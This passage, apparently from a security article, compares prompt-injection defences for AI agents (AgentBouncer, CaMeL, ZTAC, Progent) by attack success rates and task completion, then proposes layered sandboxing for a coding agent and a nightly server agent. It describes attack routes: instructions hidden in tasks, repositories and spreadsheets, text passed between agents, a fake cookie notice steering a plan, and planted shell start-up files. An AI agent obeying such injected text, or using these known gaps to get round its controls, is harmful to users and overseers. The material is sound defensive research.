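AgentBouncer combines a structural control with a model-level defence, because the operating system enforces the decisions but a model makes them in unclear cases. That model reads the task description and the agent's stated reason, so an attacker can try to influence either. Attacks that placed instructions in the task succeeded in 14.1% of trials, compared with 7.1% for those hidden in tools or repositories. The attacks were not adapted to deceive the judging model, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than the overall rate of 10.6%.

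The judging model also receives the location a program writes to but not the content. Five of 20 attempts to plant code in a shell start-up file succeeded, so such files still need protection or review.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes the whole task as a program. A second model reads outside text but has no tools. As the program runs, an interpreter tracks where each value came from and can apply a security policy before every tool call.

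Suppose the sales agent must summarise a supplier's spreadsheet and save a report. The program might open the spreadsheet, ask the second model for the totals, and write them to a fixed path. An instruction hidden in the spreadsheet can make the second model return false totals, but it cannot add a step to the program that sends an email. If the task does include an email, a policy can stop customer data from going to an unauthorised recipient. Tracking data in this way could close the gap remaining in ZTAC.

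*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, without security policies, on five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. For example, an agent copied text from a web page into its request to a messaging agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted instructions. Sending outside data through a separate channel eliminated these attacks.

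CaMeL also makes agents less flexible. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because a tool's result required a step that the program did not include. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the branches that the planning model wrote in advance.

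Adding policies can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, using four recent models on 21 messaging tasks. Without policies, their system completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL. With policies, it completed roughly twice as many, which suggests that policies made CaMeL considerably less useful. They had a reason to highlight CaMeL's weaknesses, but policies made their own system less useful too. When they forced its models to obey injected instructions, policies cut successful attacks with Opus 4.7 from 310 of 735 to none, but also cut completed tasks from 523 to 351.

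Writing a fixed plan is even harder for an agent that works by looking at a screen, because the plan must allow for every pop-up and layout. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also influence which branch of the plan the agent took. For instance, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger the plan's step for closing such notices and send the agent to a malicious site.

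### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

CaMeL's 0.2% looks much better than AgentBouncer's 10.6%, but the two tests started from very different places:

| Test | Without defence | With defence | Source of the harmful action | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTAC | 100% | 2.7% | A script | Mostly a checked effect; held requests counted separately |
| Jing's design | 98.3% | 7.7% | A prepared command | Permission from the gate and simulated sandbox; approval requests counted as permission |
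| AgentBouncer | 99.4% | 10.6% | An agent that nearly always triggered the attack | An effect on the test machine or attacker's server |
| CaMeL with several agents | 12.9% | 0.2% | A model that read hidden instructions | The benchmark's checker found the attacker's goal |

Most of the attacks used to test CaMeL would have failed without any defence. Dividing each system's result by its attack success rate without the defence would still not make the systems comparable, because they were tested against different kinds of attack. CaMeL would do little against the tool that secretly deleted a password file, since calling that tool could be a legitimate part of the plan. ZTAC would probably hold or refuse many actions that Jing counts as permitted.

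*Bounded Agents* (2026) found that the checker in AgentDojo, the benchmark from which the CaMeL test was adapted, can record an attack as failed even though the injected tool call ran. This happens when the call lacked something it needed, such as data the agent had not yet read. An attack success rate below 100% without defences therefore does not always mean that the model resisted.

A fair comparison of defences uses the same model, tasks and attacks for each. *Bounded Agents* compared its own system in this way with Progent, which enforces written policies on tool calls. Neither system let any attack through, and under attack they completed similar shares of banking tasks, 58.8% and 59.7%. On that evidence, a buyer could reasonably choose whichever is easier to maintain.

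### A coding agent on a laptop

One example is a developer working on a small Python web application alongside an agent. The developer installs packages, runs builds, and can answer an occasional question.

An allowlist and command sandbox would not interrupt this work, but in Commey's test they let through all eight attacks that planted files for other tools. Full ZTAC would hold or block those attacks, but it would also break builds and virtual environments, and somebody would have to replace the agent's tools with calls to the broker. CaMeL suits this job badly because the agent must see why a test failed before choosing its next step. AgentBouncer handles open-ended work better, but it relies on Linux features and its code was not released with the paper.

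A virtual machine containing a copy of the project is a better basis. Links in the project cannot lead to the developer's other files because those files are not in the machine. The agent can also start as many programs as a build needs. These are the layers I would combine:

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with a project copy and no shared folders | Access to the laptop's other files and services | Memory and set-up time |
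| Passwords left out of the copy; a proxy adds any necessary keys | Theft of reusable credentials | Tests may need dummy passwords |
| Network access only to listed hosts | Sending data to most other servers | A question when a new package source is needed |
| Review of a patch before it reaches the real project | Planted settings, hooks and harmful code | The developer's time after each task |

The developer then mainly decides whether to allow a new host and whether to accept the patch. Routine commands need no prompts because they run inside the machine. Nobody has tested this exact combination against the 74 attacks, so the developer should at least try the file, network and planted-task checks described earlier.

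The agent can still send source code to an allowed host, and the reviewer may overlook a subtle flaw in the patch. If the code is confidential, the developer can install packages first and then block every host except the model provider. A more resistant model is also worth choosing because it leaves fewer attempts for the other layers to stop.

### An unattended agent on a server

Now suppose the sales agent runs on a server every night. It reads suppliers' spreadsheets, calculates totals and emails a report to three managers. Nobody is there to approve its actions, so any action that normally needs approval must fail.

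This makes approvals safer but the agent less useful. In Commey's test, refusing every held request would have blocked the 14 held attacks, but the eight operations that needed approval would also have failed, so about 35 of 46 operations would have succeeded. The developer should identify operations that need approval before deployment and either permit them within narrow limits or remove them from the job.

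Here a fixed plan costs little because the steps are the same each night. The developer can write them as ordinary code and use the model only to extract figures from the spreadsheets:

1. A process without a mail tool or access to customer records opens each spreadsheet. Its only network connection is a proxy to the model provider that accepts only the company's account.
2. The model returns a region, a month and an amount. The code rejects unknown regions, invalid dates and amounts outside a plausible range.
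3. Another process calculates the totals and creates the report from a fixed template. It receives the checked values, never the spreadsheet's text.
4. A mail process sends the report. Its code fixes the three recipients, and it cannot open the spreadsheets or customer records.
5. If any step fails, the job stops and leaves a message for a person to read in the morning.

No step needs a shell or lets the model write code. Each process should still run in its own sandbox in case an attacker takes one over through a flaw in the spreadsheet parser. A virtual machine around the whole job adds protection if the server also holds other customers' data.

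The main drawback is that an unusual spreadsheet may stop the job. A false but plausible figure can also pass every check, so somebody should compare a sample of totals with the suppliers' invoices.

The log needs testing as well. When several processes wrote to Jing's log at once, it lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. That slowdown would matter little for the nightly job. The log should be stored where none of the job's processes can change old entries.

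If the unattended agent instead fixes software bugs overnight, a fixed plan will fail too often because the steps change with every bug. The laptop combination works better, with a new virtual machine for each bug and no way to approve additional hosts. The agent can leave its patch for a developer to review in the morning, but it should have no credentials for publishing the patch.
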